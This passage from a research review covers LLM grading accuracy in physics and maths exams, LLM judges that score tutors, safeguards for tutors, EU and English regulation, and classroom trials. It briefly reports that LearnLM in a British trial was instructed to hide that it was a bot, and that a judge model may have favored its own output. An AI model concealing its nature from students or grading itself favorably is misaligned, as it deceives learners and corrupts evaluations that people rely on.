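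The essay results show that average error can be misleading. Without guidance, the models gave an average mark of 52, compared with 66 from the human markers. After seeing examples of marked essays, they gave marks close to the human average, and their errors were smaller than the differences between human markers. But they still couldn't tell which essays the human markers considered good or bad, much like the imaginary grader that gave everyone a 7.

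The human markers didn't rank the work consistently either. The average Spearman correlation between two markers was only 0.05, so there was hardly any agreed order for a model to match. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a department should check whether its own markers agree on a task before asking whether an AI can mark it.

AI graders do better on physics questions with a definite answer, but their accuracy then depends heavily on the solution they receive. Without a solution, the models' combined marks on the school and textbook questions were off by an average of 12.7% of the available marks. With a correct solution, the error fell to 8.3%. When the solution contained a deliberate mistake, such as a reversed sign, the error rose to 31.6%. In five cases, all five models gave zero to a fully correct answer because it didn't match the false solution. A typing error in an answer key could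 therefore lower a whole class's marks.

Giving the models a correct solution also had a drawback. The researchers looked at cases where all five models agreed on full marks or zero and the human marker gave the opposite. With the solution, the number of wrong answers that got full marks fell from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that got zero rose from 9 to 12. Without it, the models had accepted an answer about the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool that left out the pressure of the air above the water. They had also been too strict about rounding. When a question asked how much longer a 100-meter field is than a 100-yard field, they all rejected 9.361 yards, although the human marker accepted it as equivalent to the textbook's 9.4. A solution may make this strictness worse by giving the models a narrower template to match.

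GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the answers to the physics questions, and nothing in the study was handwritten. The researchers therefore regard the results for these questions as an upper limit on how well the models would grade real students' answers.

Human graders, like AI graders, disagree most on imperfect work. Pathak and colleagues cite a study in which four instructors scored 20 handwritten physics answers. Overall agreement was 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For answers of middling quality, it was only 0.28 when the instructors graded by overall impression, but 0.89 when they used a checklist. Partial credit seems to be hard for both humans and AI because a general rubric doesn't specify how much half-right work is worth. Pathak and colleagues had no second set of independent human marks, so nobody knows whether another examiner would have matched the official partial credit more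 than a third of the time.

### Agreement, consistency and feedback

A grader can agree with a human on average but mark the same paper differently each time, repeat the same wrong mark, or give the right mark with a wrong explanation. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System*, AlGhamdi (2026) measured agreement, consistency and the correctness of explanations separately. Claude Code, an AI agent that can open files and run programs, graded a 20-mark midterm exam taken by 60 students in Saudi Arabia, with answers handwritten in Arabic and English. The exam was in computer graphics, not mathematics or physics, but it included drawings and reasoning.

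On 20 of the papers, the AI's totals correlated at 0.97 with AlGhamdi's, with a mean absolute error (MAE) of 0.85 marks. These figures are too favorable because AlGhamdi had already compared the two sets of marks and corrected those that seemed wrong, sometimes raising a human mark to match the AI's. On 15 other papers, whose marks nobody changed, the MAE was 1.45, and the AI was 1.18 marks too generous on average.

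Claude Code graded those 15 papers again a week later. Its two sets of marks differed by 0.78 marks on average, less than its marks differed from the human grader's. Averaging repeated gradings would reduce the random part of its error but leave nearly all of its tendency to give higher marks than the human.

AlGhamdi also checked whether the feedback was accurate, and the results varied with the type of question:

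| Type of question | Agreement with the human (QWK) | Consistency between runs | Accurate explanations of lost marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.98 | 0.92 | 92% |
| Short written answers | 0.73 | 0.78 | 93% |
| Drawing | 0.74 | 0.52 | 27% |
| Analysis | 0.67 | 0.82 | 99% |
| Evaluating an argument | 0.65 | 0.83 | 100% |

The consistency column gives the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in marks that comes from differences between the papers rather than between the two gradings. The drawings stand out because only 3 of 11 explanations of lost marks were accurate, even though their agreement with the human marks looks ordinary. A student who got a fair mark for a drawing would often have been given the wrong reason for losing marks.

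Conversely, the feedback on analysis questions was nearly always accurate, even though the AI's marks agreed less well with the human marker's. On two parts of one question, QWK was 0.26 and 0.15, apparently because the AI gave marks for correct definitions that didn't address the question. AlGhamdi was the only human marker and the only judge of the feedback, so these percentages depend on one person's opinion.

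### What this means for quizzes and exams

A wrong mark on a practice quiz does little harm if the student can challenge it, and quick feedback may matter more than perfect grading. Levine and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Flash accurate enough for this use if students know it makes mistakes. They also suggest showing students the transcription before they submit, so they can retake a bad photograph.

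Grading errors in the student's favour still need attention. Unlike a student who loses a mark unfairly, one who gets full marks for a wrong answer such as g cos θ has no reason to question the grade. The quiz could show the worked solution with every mark, including full marks, so that students can compare it with their own answers.

When an exam decides a grade or a place, errors of one or two marks matter near the boundaries. AlGhamdi's system flagged papers within two marks of a grade boundary for review. The boundaries were 10, 14 and 17 out of 20, so the rule covered every total from 8 to 19. The system flagged 46 of the 60 papers, mainly for this reason, and AlGhamdi reviewed every report before entering a grade. This review safeguarded the students' marks but took time, so the system must have saved less time than its 45 minutes of grading suggests.

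Checking only the doubtful cases would save more time. In the second olympiad round, GPT-5.5 reported its confidence in each mark, and its high-confidence marks were closer to the official ones. In the final camp, 1,724 of the 1,898 question parts received a high-confidence mark with no flag, so these marks would have been accepted without checking. However, 87 of them were off by more than one mark, an average of over three such errors for each of the 26 students.

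Disagreement between models may also signal grading errors. On the school and textbook questions, Yeadon and colleagues found that the 20% of answers on which the models differed most contained 59% of the total error. Selecting answers by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random on plots, and it was worse than random on essays. The method works when a question has one right answer, since two models that disagree can't both be correct, but it can't catch errors that all the models share.

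For now, the safest way to use AI in grading an important exam is as a second marker. The examiners mark the papers as usual, the AI marks them independently, and someone checks again wherever their marks differ widely. Pathak and colleagues recommend this, and it also fits the rules in England, where the exam regulator doesn't accept AI as the only marker. It may not reduce the work, but it can catch a tired examiner's mistakes. For example, about 20 people spend two and a half days grading the national olympiad exam, often for more than 12 hours a day.

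### LLM judges that score tutors

Researchers also use LLM judges to grade AI tutors. SafeTutors and TutorMoments both depend on them, so grading errors can mislead people about the tutors.

Lee and colleagues compared four LLM judges with three people who rated 200 tutoring dialogues. The judges' agreement with the majority human rating, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.74 to 0.91. The three people agreed with each other much less, at 0.51 for clear dialogues and 0.55 for borderline ones.

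A majority vote is more reliable than any single voter, so this doesn't prove that the judges are better than people. Suppose each person is right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question with equally common answers, and their errors are independent. Two people would then have a kappa of 0.49 with each other, while an equally accurate judge would have a kappa of 0.61 with the majority. Lee and colleagues' best judges score well above 0.61, so they probably are good at the task, but the raw comparison exaggerates their advantage.

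How accurately an LLM grades also depends on what it is grading. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), eight people with experience tutoring mathematics rated replies that an LLM had also scored. The Spearman correlation between their ratings and the LLM's was 0.79 for how caring a reply was but only 0.54 for how useful it was. A benchmark that combined the two scores would measure care more accurately than usefulness. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) reports a larger failure on one of its measures of students' conversations with AI, where LLMs gave an average rating of 3.00 and people gave 1.49.

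Even random errors by a judge hide differences between tutors. The creators of a tutor for logical fallacies, in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (2026), accepted their judge as reliable because it was at least 80% accurate on every measure. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of good replies and 80% of bad ones. If one tutor's replies are good 90% of the time and another's 70%, the judge will pass

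0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% and 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 62%.

The real gap of 20 points is measured as 12. The 80% accuracy figure is uncertain because the check used only 30 dialogues for each measure. A judge that got 24 of 30 right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 63% to 90%.

A judge's errors can reverse a ranking if they favor one tutor. Suppose the judge passes every good reply, but also passes 10% of a plain tutor's bad replies and 50% of a more fluent tutor's. If 80% of the plain tutor's replies are good and 70% of the fluent one's are, the judge passes 82% and 85%, so the worse tutor ranks higher. A developer who trained a tutor to score well with this judge would be rewarding fluency. A judge that favors its own output, as Claude Opus 4.8 may have done in TutorMoments, can also reverse a ranking. Yeadon and colleagues' experiment with false solutions suggests that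 if a benchmark's reference answer is wrong, the judge will mark down the tutors that are right.

Human review of an AI judge's labels can be a weaker check than it looks. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), a study of chemistry tutoring, refined a judge's instructions until it agreed closely with people (average kappa 0.86). Two people then reviewed each of its labels and confirmed or replaced it, and the resulting labels became the standard of correctness. But *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that people become less accurate when an AI first shows them a wrong suggestion, because they may accept it. It is safer for people to label the dialogues before they see the judge's answers.

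*Modernizing Ground Truth* also describes a test for deciding whether an LLM can replace a human annotator. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples, and the LLM passes if it matches the group at least as well as a single person does. This avoids unfairly comparing the LLM's agreement with the majority to two people's agreement with each other. Researchers comparing tutors would also have to run the test separately on each tutor's replies, because an LLM that passes overall may still be too lenient with one tutor.

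## Ways to make a tutor more reliable

Some safeguards give the model better information before it writes a reply, and others check the reply before the student sees it. None catches every kind of error, so the best choice depends on which errors a tutor tends to make.

### Supplying the answer and the likely misconception

A platform that sets its own problems can put a checked solution in the model's instructions. The model then doesn't have to solve the problem, which removes most errors in the answer itself. The platform Eedi can also include the reason the student probably went wrong. Its library holds more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions, and each wrong option matches a common misconception, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*.

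In one question, the student has to find the value of 2r² − 4r when r = −2. The model receives the option the student chose, an explanation of the mistake and the correct working, 2 × 4 + 8 = 16. It also receives the student's year group and predicted quiz score, and an instruction not to give the answer.

The model can still misdescribe the student's work, as GPT-4 sometimes did in the Munich statistics exam. The chosen option is also imperfect evidence of a misconception, because a student who is guessing may pick the same one. Problems that students bring from elsewhere have no checked solution. If a supplied solution is wrong, it may mislead everyone who gets that problem.

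### Calculators and algebra programs

A model can pass its calculations to other software. One small model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong when it predicted the digits itself. A model with access to a calculator can write the expression in a form the calculator can run, get back 1,505, and continue its reply from there.

A computer algebra program does the same with symbols. To test whether 3x − 12 is a correct expansion of 3(x − 4), it subtracts one expression from the other and simplifies. The difference is zero, so the expansion is correct. If a student writes 3x − 4 instead, the difference is −8, so the answer is wrong. The same test shows that √4 and 2 are equal, so a tutor that uses it won't reject a correct answer just because of its form.

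A calculator can't check whether the tutor has chosen the right calculation. If a tutor uses g cos 30° instead of g sin 30° for a block on a slope, the calculator will do the arithmetic correctly, but the speed will be wrong. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* found far more errors of reasoning and understanding than of arithmetic and algebra, so a calculator would not have fixed most of them.

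A check can also be too narrow. A student who divides both sides of x² = 3x by x gets x = 3 and loses the solution x = 0. Software that only substitutes the student's answer into the equation will accept x = 3, because 3 satisfies the equation.

### Why majority voting fails on repeated mistakes

In majority voting, the model solves a problem several times and the software keeps the most common answer. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least two of three attempts are right is

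p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

For p = 0.8, this is about 0.90. More attempts raise it further, but only if the right answer is the one the model gives most often:

| Attempts | Vote is right if each attempt is right 80% of the time | Vote is right if each attempt is right 30% of the time and otherwise gives one particular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 30% |
| 3 | 90% | 22% |
| 5 | 94% | 16% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 5% |

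Voting can select the right answer even when a model is right only 30% of the time, as long as its wrong answers all differ. It therefore worked well on early ChatGPT's algebra, but it could not have helped GPT-5.2 with the question about the drone and the boat, because with its reasoning mode off the model chose the same wrong option every time.

Voting can make such errors more common even as it raises average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on nine problems out of ten, and on the tenth it performs as in the last column of the table. Voting over 15 attempts raises its overall accuracy from 75% to 90%, but the model now gives the student the wrong answer to the tenth problem 95% of the time.

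A split vote is a useful sign of doubt, and a platform could then withhold the answer or ask a person. A unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it seems, because one model can repeat the same mistake. Combining different models should help, since they are less likely to share a mistake.

Voting also needs answers that software can compare. It can check the solution a tutor relies on, but not what the tutor says to the student, because ten differently worded hints have no majority.

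### Checking each reply or each step

A second model can check a draft of the tutor's reply and send it back if it finds a mistake. Suppose a checker as accurate as Khan Academy's LLM judge read 1,000 drafts, 10 of them wrong. It would catch about six of the wrong drafts and also flag about 50 correct ones. If the tutor rewrote every flagged draft, the false alarms would only make students wait a little longer. About four wrong drafts would still reach students, along with any errors in the rewritten ones.

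A checker is least useful when it shares the tutor's weaknesses. If both models misread a diagram in the same way, the checker will approve the wrong answer. It should do better if it has information the tutor lacked, such as a verified solution. It should probably also solve the problem before it sees the tutor's draft, since a suggested answer can influence the answer a model reaches.

Some physics homework systems check each line of the student's work. Andes, an early intelligent tutoring system for physics, did this with rules people had written in advance, but it is hard to foresee every valid route through a problem. *aiPlato* (Dange, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that uses AI. Students type or handwrite a solution, and the software extracts the equations, comments on them and gives partial credit for each step.

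In one example, a student calculating the gravitational force inside a planet used a surface area instead of a volume. The system identified the two faulty lines and gave a hint without revealing the answer. A program that tracks units could also catch this error, because density times area gives kilograms per meter instead of kilograms. It would miss the error if a student used the mass of the whole planet instead of the mass closer to the center than the object, because both are in kilograms.

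Dange and colleagues studied 87 students in a mechanics course at the University of Texas at Arlington, who could use aiPlato for four optional extra-credit assignments. All 61 students who tried one of the problems asked aiPlato to evaluate their work, making 152 such requests, while only nine asked to see the next step. Students who attempted more than 70% of the problems averaged 85% on the final exam, compared with 72% for those who attempted fewer than 30%.

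Exam scores remained linked to use of the system after the researchers adjusted for earlier marks. However, students who do optional work may also study more in other ways, so this is weak evidence that the system helped. Two of the four authors are also affiliated with the company that makes it. Doodles and crossed-out work often caused errors in reading handwriting. Neither usage nor exam scores measure how often the feedback was right.

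### Retrieval from a textbook

With retrieval, the software searches a textbook for a passage related to the student's question and adds it to the model's instructions. This can keep the tutor close to the course's definitions and notation. Retrieval is most useful for conceptual questions, such as why the product of two negative numbers is positive.

*Designing Safe and Relevant Generative Chats for Math Learning* (Levonian, Henkel and colleagues, 2025) tested retrieval with GPT-3.5 for Rori, the WhatsApp tutor, on 51 real student questions. Three of the researchers rated the retrieved passages, and by their average ratings only a third were at least partly relevant. Almost 30% were not on the right topic. The raters often disagreed, so these shares are rough.

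Levonian and colleagues also varied how strongly the instructions told the model to use the passage. They scored each reply from 0 to 2 for how closely it followed the textbook. The average was 0.90 with strong guidance, 0.59 with light guidance and 0.52 with none. People preferred the replies written with light guidance, even though these followed the textbook only slightly more closely than replies written with no guidance. The judges weren't students, and they may have preferred replies for reasons other than accuracy.

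Retrieval can correct a misremembered formula, such as πr² instead of 2πr for the circumference of a circle, but it can't ensure that the model picks the right formula for a problem or uses it correctly. Newer models probably gain less from retrieval than GPT-3.5 did, at least in school mathematics, where they seldom misremember formulas.

### Human review in the LearnLM and Eedi trial

A person can also read every message before the student sees it. Google and Eedi tested this in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025, with 165 students aged 13 to 15. Google's LearnLM model drafted the messages, and 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved, edited or replaced them.

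Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. They were randomly assigned to receive either a prewritten hint (91 students) or a tutoring chat (74 students) when they got the first question of a unit wrong. Each chat session was then randomly assigned to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. The screen looked the same in both cases.

| Outcome | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
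|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the mistake on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The results adjust for students' earlier performance. Both kinds of tutoring clearly did better than hints within the unit, where students could retry the same question straight after getting help. Performance on the next topic is a better test of learning because students had to answer a new question.

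LearnLM's advantage over human tutors there was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. Under the researchers' statistical model, the true difference has a 95% chance of lying in that range and a 93.6% chance of favoring LearnLM. This is encouraging, but LearnLM may have had no advantage or a small disadvantage.

The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts with no edits or a change of only one or two characters, often to remove an emoji. Their reasons for editing were mostly about teaching:

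- **Pace (44.3% of edits).** LearnLM asked a student who had found the right answer to explain it, and the tutor gave a short explanation instead. Tutors reported that students lost patience when the questions continued after they had solved the problem.
- **Clarity (33.6%).** LearnLM asked what subtracting 0 from 20 meant on a graph. The tutor asked how many students were in the class.
- **Tone (19.5%).** Tutors made messages more personal, for example by recognizing a student they had helped before.

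The tutors also identified five factual errors. Two were the wrong common factor and the stray foreign word described earlier. In the other three, LearnLM asked for three numbers instead of two, reported that a student had chosen "Certain" instead of "Impossible", and gave the value of an option as 0.3 instead of 0.5. Supplying the model with a solution may not prevent these three, because they were mistakes about the exchange itself.

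The search for errors covered only the messages that tutors had changed, so the count excludes any error that a tutor approved. With one known error in about 700 drafts, a reviewer could easily get into the habit of approving everything.

A person approved every message in the trial, so it did not test an unsupervised tutor. LearnLM also had the question, the correct answer and the likely misconception in its instructions, which a general chatbot usually lacks. The trial can't support the conclusion in Stanford SCALE's *Research Notes*, which treats the results as a sign that AI can be reliable "on its own".

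A reader commenting on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* pointed out that tutors revised LearnLM's messages, but nobody revised the messages tutors wrote themselves. Some of LearnLM's advantage may come from having two contributors to each message. On the other hand, three of the five tutors interviewed had picked up new teaching ideas from LearnLM. If they used these when tutoring alone, the measured gap would understate LearnLM's advantage.

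Human review also limits how cheaply a school can offer tutoring. Fourteen of the 17 tutors said LearnLM was most useful for helping them support several students at once, but the trial could not measure how many more students each tutor could handle. Without a reviewer, students would have to catch the errors themselves. No More Marking notes that when a teacher makes a mistake in class, several puzzled students may raise their hands. A student alone with a chatbot has no classmates to confirm their doubts, and warnings by themselves have done little to help people spot wrong advice.

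### AI suggestions for human tutors

The other trial that Stanford SCALE summarizes tested an AI that advises a human tutor and never writes to the student. In *Tutor CoPilot*, Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) based the AI's instructions on how experienced teachers explained their responses to students' mistakes. During a chat, the tutor can press a button to see three suggested replies, then edit one, ask for new ones or choose another teaching strategy.

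The trial ran for seven weeks in spring 2024 with 783 paid tutors and 1,013 students in grades 3 to 6 in a southern US school district. About half the tutors, chosen at random, had access to the tool. Their students passed the short test on the session's topic 66% of the time, compared with 62% for the other tutors' students. Among students of the lowest-rated tutors, the pass rate was 65% if the tutor had access and 56% if not. Tutors with access also asked students to explain their thinking about 10% more often and gave less generic praise.

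Access to the tool raised the pass rate by 4 points, and Wang and colleagues estimate that using it raised the rate by 14. This implies that tutors with access used it in about three sessions out of ten (4/14 ≈ 0.29).

Scores on the end-of-year mathematics test did not improve significantly, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting a gain. The researchers randomized the tutors, although Stanford SCALE describes the students as randomly assigned. The platform matched students with tutors almost at random at each session, so most students worked with both tutors who had the tool and tutors who didn't, and few had much exposure to it.

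Some tutors found the suggestions too advanced and had to simplify them for the student's grade. The inexperienced tutors who gained most from the tool may also find it harder to catch a mathematical error, since a tutor who needs help with an explanation may not notice that it is wrong. The trial measured students' results and tutors' teaching strategies, not the accuracy of the suggestions.

### Official standards and law in late 2026

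The Department for Education's *Generative AI* sets out product safety standards for companies that supply schools and colleges in England. The department published this guidance in January 2025 and added standards in January 2026, including some on cognitive development.

Under the new standards, products should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples by default. They should start with hints or partial steps and show a full solution only after the student has made a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often students ask the AI to do their thinking for them. These rules should make tutors give away answers less often, but withholding worked examples by default may not suit a beginner who has no idea how to start.

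The standards are less specific about accuracy. Suppliers should test new versions before release and support their claims with evidence, and products should avoid flattery and unjustified confidence. The standards do not set a maximum error rate, so a school still has to ask how often a tutor gets the mathematics wrong.

Products should also avoid names and characters that suggest a person. In the British trial, which took place before the update, LearnLM was given a tutor's name in its instructions and instructed to hide that it was a bot. Students did know beforehand, however, that their tutors might use AI.

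The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. Its list of high-risk uses, which Media & Learning (2026) reproduce, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes. Examples in the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* show where the boundary lies:

| Use of AI | Treatment |
|---|---|
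| Proposing grades for tests that count toward a final evaluation | High-risk |
| Reporting on students' progress, if teachers use the reports to decide grades | High-risk |
| Giving pronunciation feedback that only the student uses | Not high-risk |
| Averaging grades that already exist | Exempt as a narrow procedural task |

By the same reasoning, a mathematics tutor used only for practice would probably not be high-risk, but it could become so if teachers used its marks when deciding grades. The exemptions don't cover listed systems that profile people, according to the text of the Act in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission published more detailed guidance in May 2026, the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

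An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties for educational systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties start on August 2, 2028, for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

Other parts of the Act already apply. Piñeiro (2026) reports in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* that duties to help people recognize when they are dealing with an AI began on August 2, 2026. A company that passes off its AI tutor as a person could therefore be breaking EU law, even if the tutor never grades any work.

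## What trials found about learning

Safeguards can improve a tutor's answers, but only testing students can show whether students learn more. Results so far vary widely. At one university, course grades fell by 0.37 SD where students had access to an AI assistant. At another, students learned at least 0.73 SD more from an AI tutor than from a good physics class. The trials also differed in their students, comparison groups and tests, so the tutors may explain only part of the difference in results.

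### Two influential experiments from 2023

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani and colleagues, appeared in the journal PNAS in 2025 and reports an experiment from fall 2023. According to The Hechinger Report, nearly 1,000 Turkish students in grades 9 to 11 practiced mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, each on a different topic. In each session, a teacher reviewed the topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a test without AI.

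In one trial, researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice with one of two GPT-4 chatbots or with no technology. Tech & Learning's *High school math students used a GPT-4 AI tutor. They did worse* explains that GPT Base worked like ordinary ChatGPT and gave away answers, while GPT Tutor had instructions to help students find the answer without revealing it.

Compared with students who had no technology, those with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems but scored 17% lower on the test, while those with GPT Tutor solved 127% more and scored about the same on the test. These changes are relative, so if students without technology had averaged 30 out of 100 in both practice and the test, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 44 in practice and 25 on the test, and the GPT Tutor group about 68 and 30.

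Students often asked GPT Base for the answer, and the researchers think they used it as a crutch. In surveys, students with GPT Base didn't realize they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the test.

GPT-4 also solved only about half of the problems. It used a wrong approach 42% of the time and made arithmetic errors 8% of the time. GPT Tutor largely avoided these errors because the researchers gave it the correct solutions. The two chatbots differed in both accuracy and how readily they gave answers, so the trial can't show which difference removed the harm. Students also took the test soon after they practiced, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

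The other experiment, also from fall 2023, had a much better result for AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI tutor with an active-learning class, where students work on problems together with an instructor's help. The 194 participants were taking Harvard's physics course for life sciences students. They studied surface tension one week and fluid flow the next, using the tutor for one topic and attending class for the other, in an order assigned at random. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), the team wrote instructions for each lesson so that the tutor would behave like an experienced instructor.

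Students learned about twice as much with the AI tutor as in class, based on tests taken right after each lesson. The website Live in the Future reports an advantage of 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and a study time of 49 minutes with the tutor compared with 60 in class. The result is impressive because the class used active learning, which is a demanding comparison.

But each test covered only the lesson students had just finished. A large effect on a narrow test can be small on a broad exam. Suppose an exam covers 20 topics equally, and students' scores on any two topics have a correlation of 0.5. A tutor that raised scores by 1 SD on one topic would raise the exam total by about 0.07 SD. Kestin and colleagues tested two topics and did not show whether the tutor could produce similar gains over a whole course, or whether students would keep them.

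### Khanmigo in Tennessee

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports the longest trial, which covers two school years, 2024–25 and 2025–26, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The students were below grade level and attended small-group remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes a day. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which asked guiding questions and withheld answers. The other grades kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software without an AI tutor.

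The outcome was the score on a general mathematics test that the district gives every student three times a year. Students in grades with Khanmigo gained about 0.06 SD more over a school year. The estimate was 0.02 SD for the first year and 0.08 SD for the second, though chance could explain the difference between the years.

These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions because their scores improved. For students who stayed in the sessions for the whole second year, Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD. Khan Academy's founder prefers this figure (Khan, in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*). The estimate is based on the assumption that students benefit only while they attend, so it is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

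The gain may have come from the practice problems, not from the AI. An earlier study, which Oreopoulos and Low use as a benchmark, estimated that an hour of Khan Academy without AI raised scores on the same test by 0.0047 SD on average. In classes that turned practice into mastered skills most efficiently, the figure was 0.0086 SD. The Tennessee students practiced for about 10.8 hours in the second year, so practice alone would predict a gain of

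10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05 SD to 10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09 SD.

The measured gain of 0.08 SD lies within this range. Khanmigo may have added a little or nothing. The trial didn't isolate its effect because no group used Khan Academy without it.

Students didn't write to Khanmigo much. Oreopoulos and Low matched messages to exercises for 563 students in the second year. Almost all of them (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student did so on only a third of practice days. Even when they made mistakes, the median student wrote to it in only 17% of those exercises.

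Only 14.5% of the messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. About 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, 13% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer, and 9% were off-task, such as requests for jokes. A bare answer isn't necessarily a sign of laziness, since a question such as "What is 6 × 8?" needs only a number.

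In January 2026, during the trial, Khan Academy made the Khanmigo chat open by itself soon after the page loaded. Before that, students had to click to open it. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote, so the extra click doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to using the chat. Khan told Chalkbeat that the results show "how much motivation matters."

Students who mastered more skills each week made larger gains on the test. After adjusting for skills mastered, the researchers did not find larger gains among students who chatted more. This is weak evidence against the tutor, because struggling students may chat more. If chatting helps students master skills, adjusting for those skills would also hide its benefit.

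### Gemini lessons in Sierra Leone

Students used AI much more in a trial where teachers built lessons around it. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 mathematics classes at 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, researchers randomly assigned some classes to use Guided Learning, Gemini's teaching mode, in two of their four weekly lessons for eight weeks. The other classes continued with normal lessons, so both groups had the same amount of class time.

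Teachers in both groups received the same one-day training. In a Gemini lesson, the teacher introduced the topic and wrote starter prompts, and students worked with Gemini in pairs, sharing a device. The class then discussed what they had learned, and the teacher summed up. Students used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, more than the 12 hours the researchers had requested.

An outside company wrote the tests. Half the questions covered topics from the trial period, and the rest covered broader or earlier material. The Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), so the true effect could be anything from tiny to large. This estimate adjusts for earlier scores, as the researchers had planned. The adjustment mattered because the Gemini classes had started about 0.17 SD behind. Without it, the estimate was 0.22 SD and not statistically significant.

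Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress in low- and middle-income countries. The figure is this large because they assume that students there typically gain only about 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year.

Stronger students benefited most. If b is a student's score before the trial, in SD above or below the average, the estimated effect of Gemini is

0.25 + 0.195b.

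The estimated gain is about 0.45 SD for a student who started 1 SD above average, but only 0.06 SD for one who started 1 SD below. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading is one of the barriers for students who start behind, but students who read English better before the trial did not clearly gain more.

The gain appeared only in grade 8, where it was about 0.35 standard deviations. In grade 7, the Gemini classes did slightly worse than the others. The grade 7 estimate is uncertain because it comes from only 16 classes, but the overall average probably doesn't describe either grade well.

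The classes that used Gemini also got devices, work in pairs and special lesson plans that the comparison classes didn't, and some of these might have helped without AI. Google was also testing its own product, although the outside company scored the tests without knowing which students had used Gemini. Khawar, Roman Munoz and Valdes Aspillaga (2026) have registered a similar trial in India, *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning*, which will measure science scores.

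### Physics revision in England

There is much less evidence for school physics than for mathematics. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which students aged about 13 to 15 revised science for about 30 minutes a week over four weeks. Students were randomly assigned to use Medly, an AI platform that sets exam questions and marks written answers, or to revise the same topic with other resources of their choice.

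In physics, the Medly group scored 2.9 marks higher than the comparison group on a 35-mark atomic structure test, an effect of 0.31 SD. The comparison group could use other websites, so Medly apparently did better than ordinary revision, not just no revision.

The trial's main weakness is that 38% of the physics students never took the final test. Across all three sciences, 33% of the comparison group dropped out, compared with 28% of the Medly group, which would make the comparison unfair if the students who dropped out differed between the groups. The test was also close to what Medly teaches, and the students' own teachers approved the marks.

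### When few students use the tutor

As with Tutor CoPilot, access to a tutor has a smaller average effect than using it, because some students don't open it. If 15% of students use a tutor and each of them gains 0.3 SD, the average gain among all students offered it is only 0.045 SD. The number of students a trial needs is proportional to 1/effect², so detecting this gain would take about 44 times as many students as if everyone used the tutor.

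Susanna Loeb, who directs a tutoring research center at Stanford, calls low use researchers' "biggest finding" in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. In one study by the center, two districts expected young children to use an AI reading tutor for two 30-minute sessions a week, but the children averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, according to LA School Report. One of the researchers told Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026) that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked.

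The results of a trial at the University of Maryland are hard to explain because use was low. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, covers 2,379 undergraduates in fall 2025, in courses ranging from mathematics and biology to English. The researchers randomly chose half of 30 instructors to add an AI assistant to their course websites. The assistant ran on GPT-4o and drew on the instructor's course materials.

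In comparisons between sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant had final grades 0.37 SD lower than students without it. Their recorded participation on the course website, such as quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, was 0.90 SD lower. When the comparison also included courses that could only be matched with similar ones, grades were 0.29 SD lower, but this result is less certain (p < 0.10). The estimated losses were more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not complete college.

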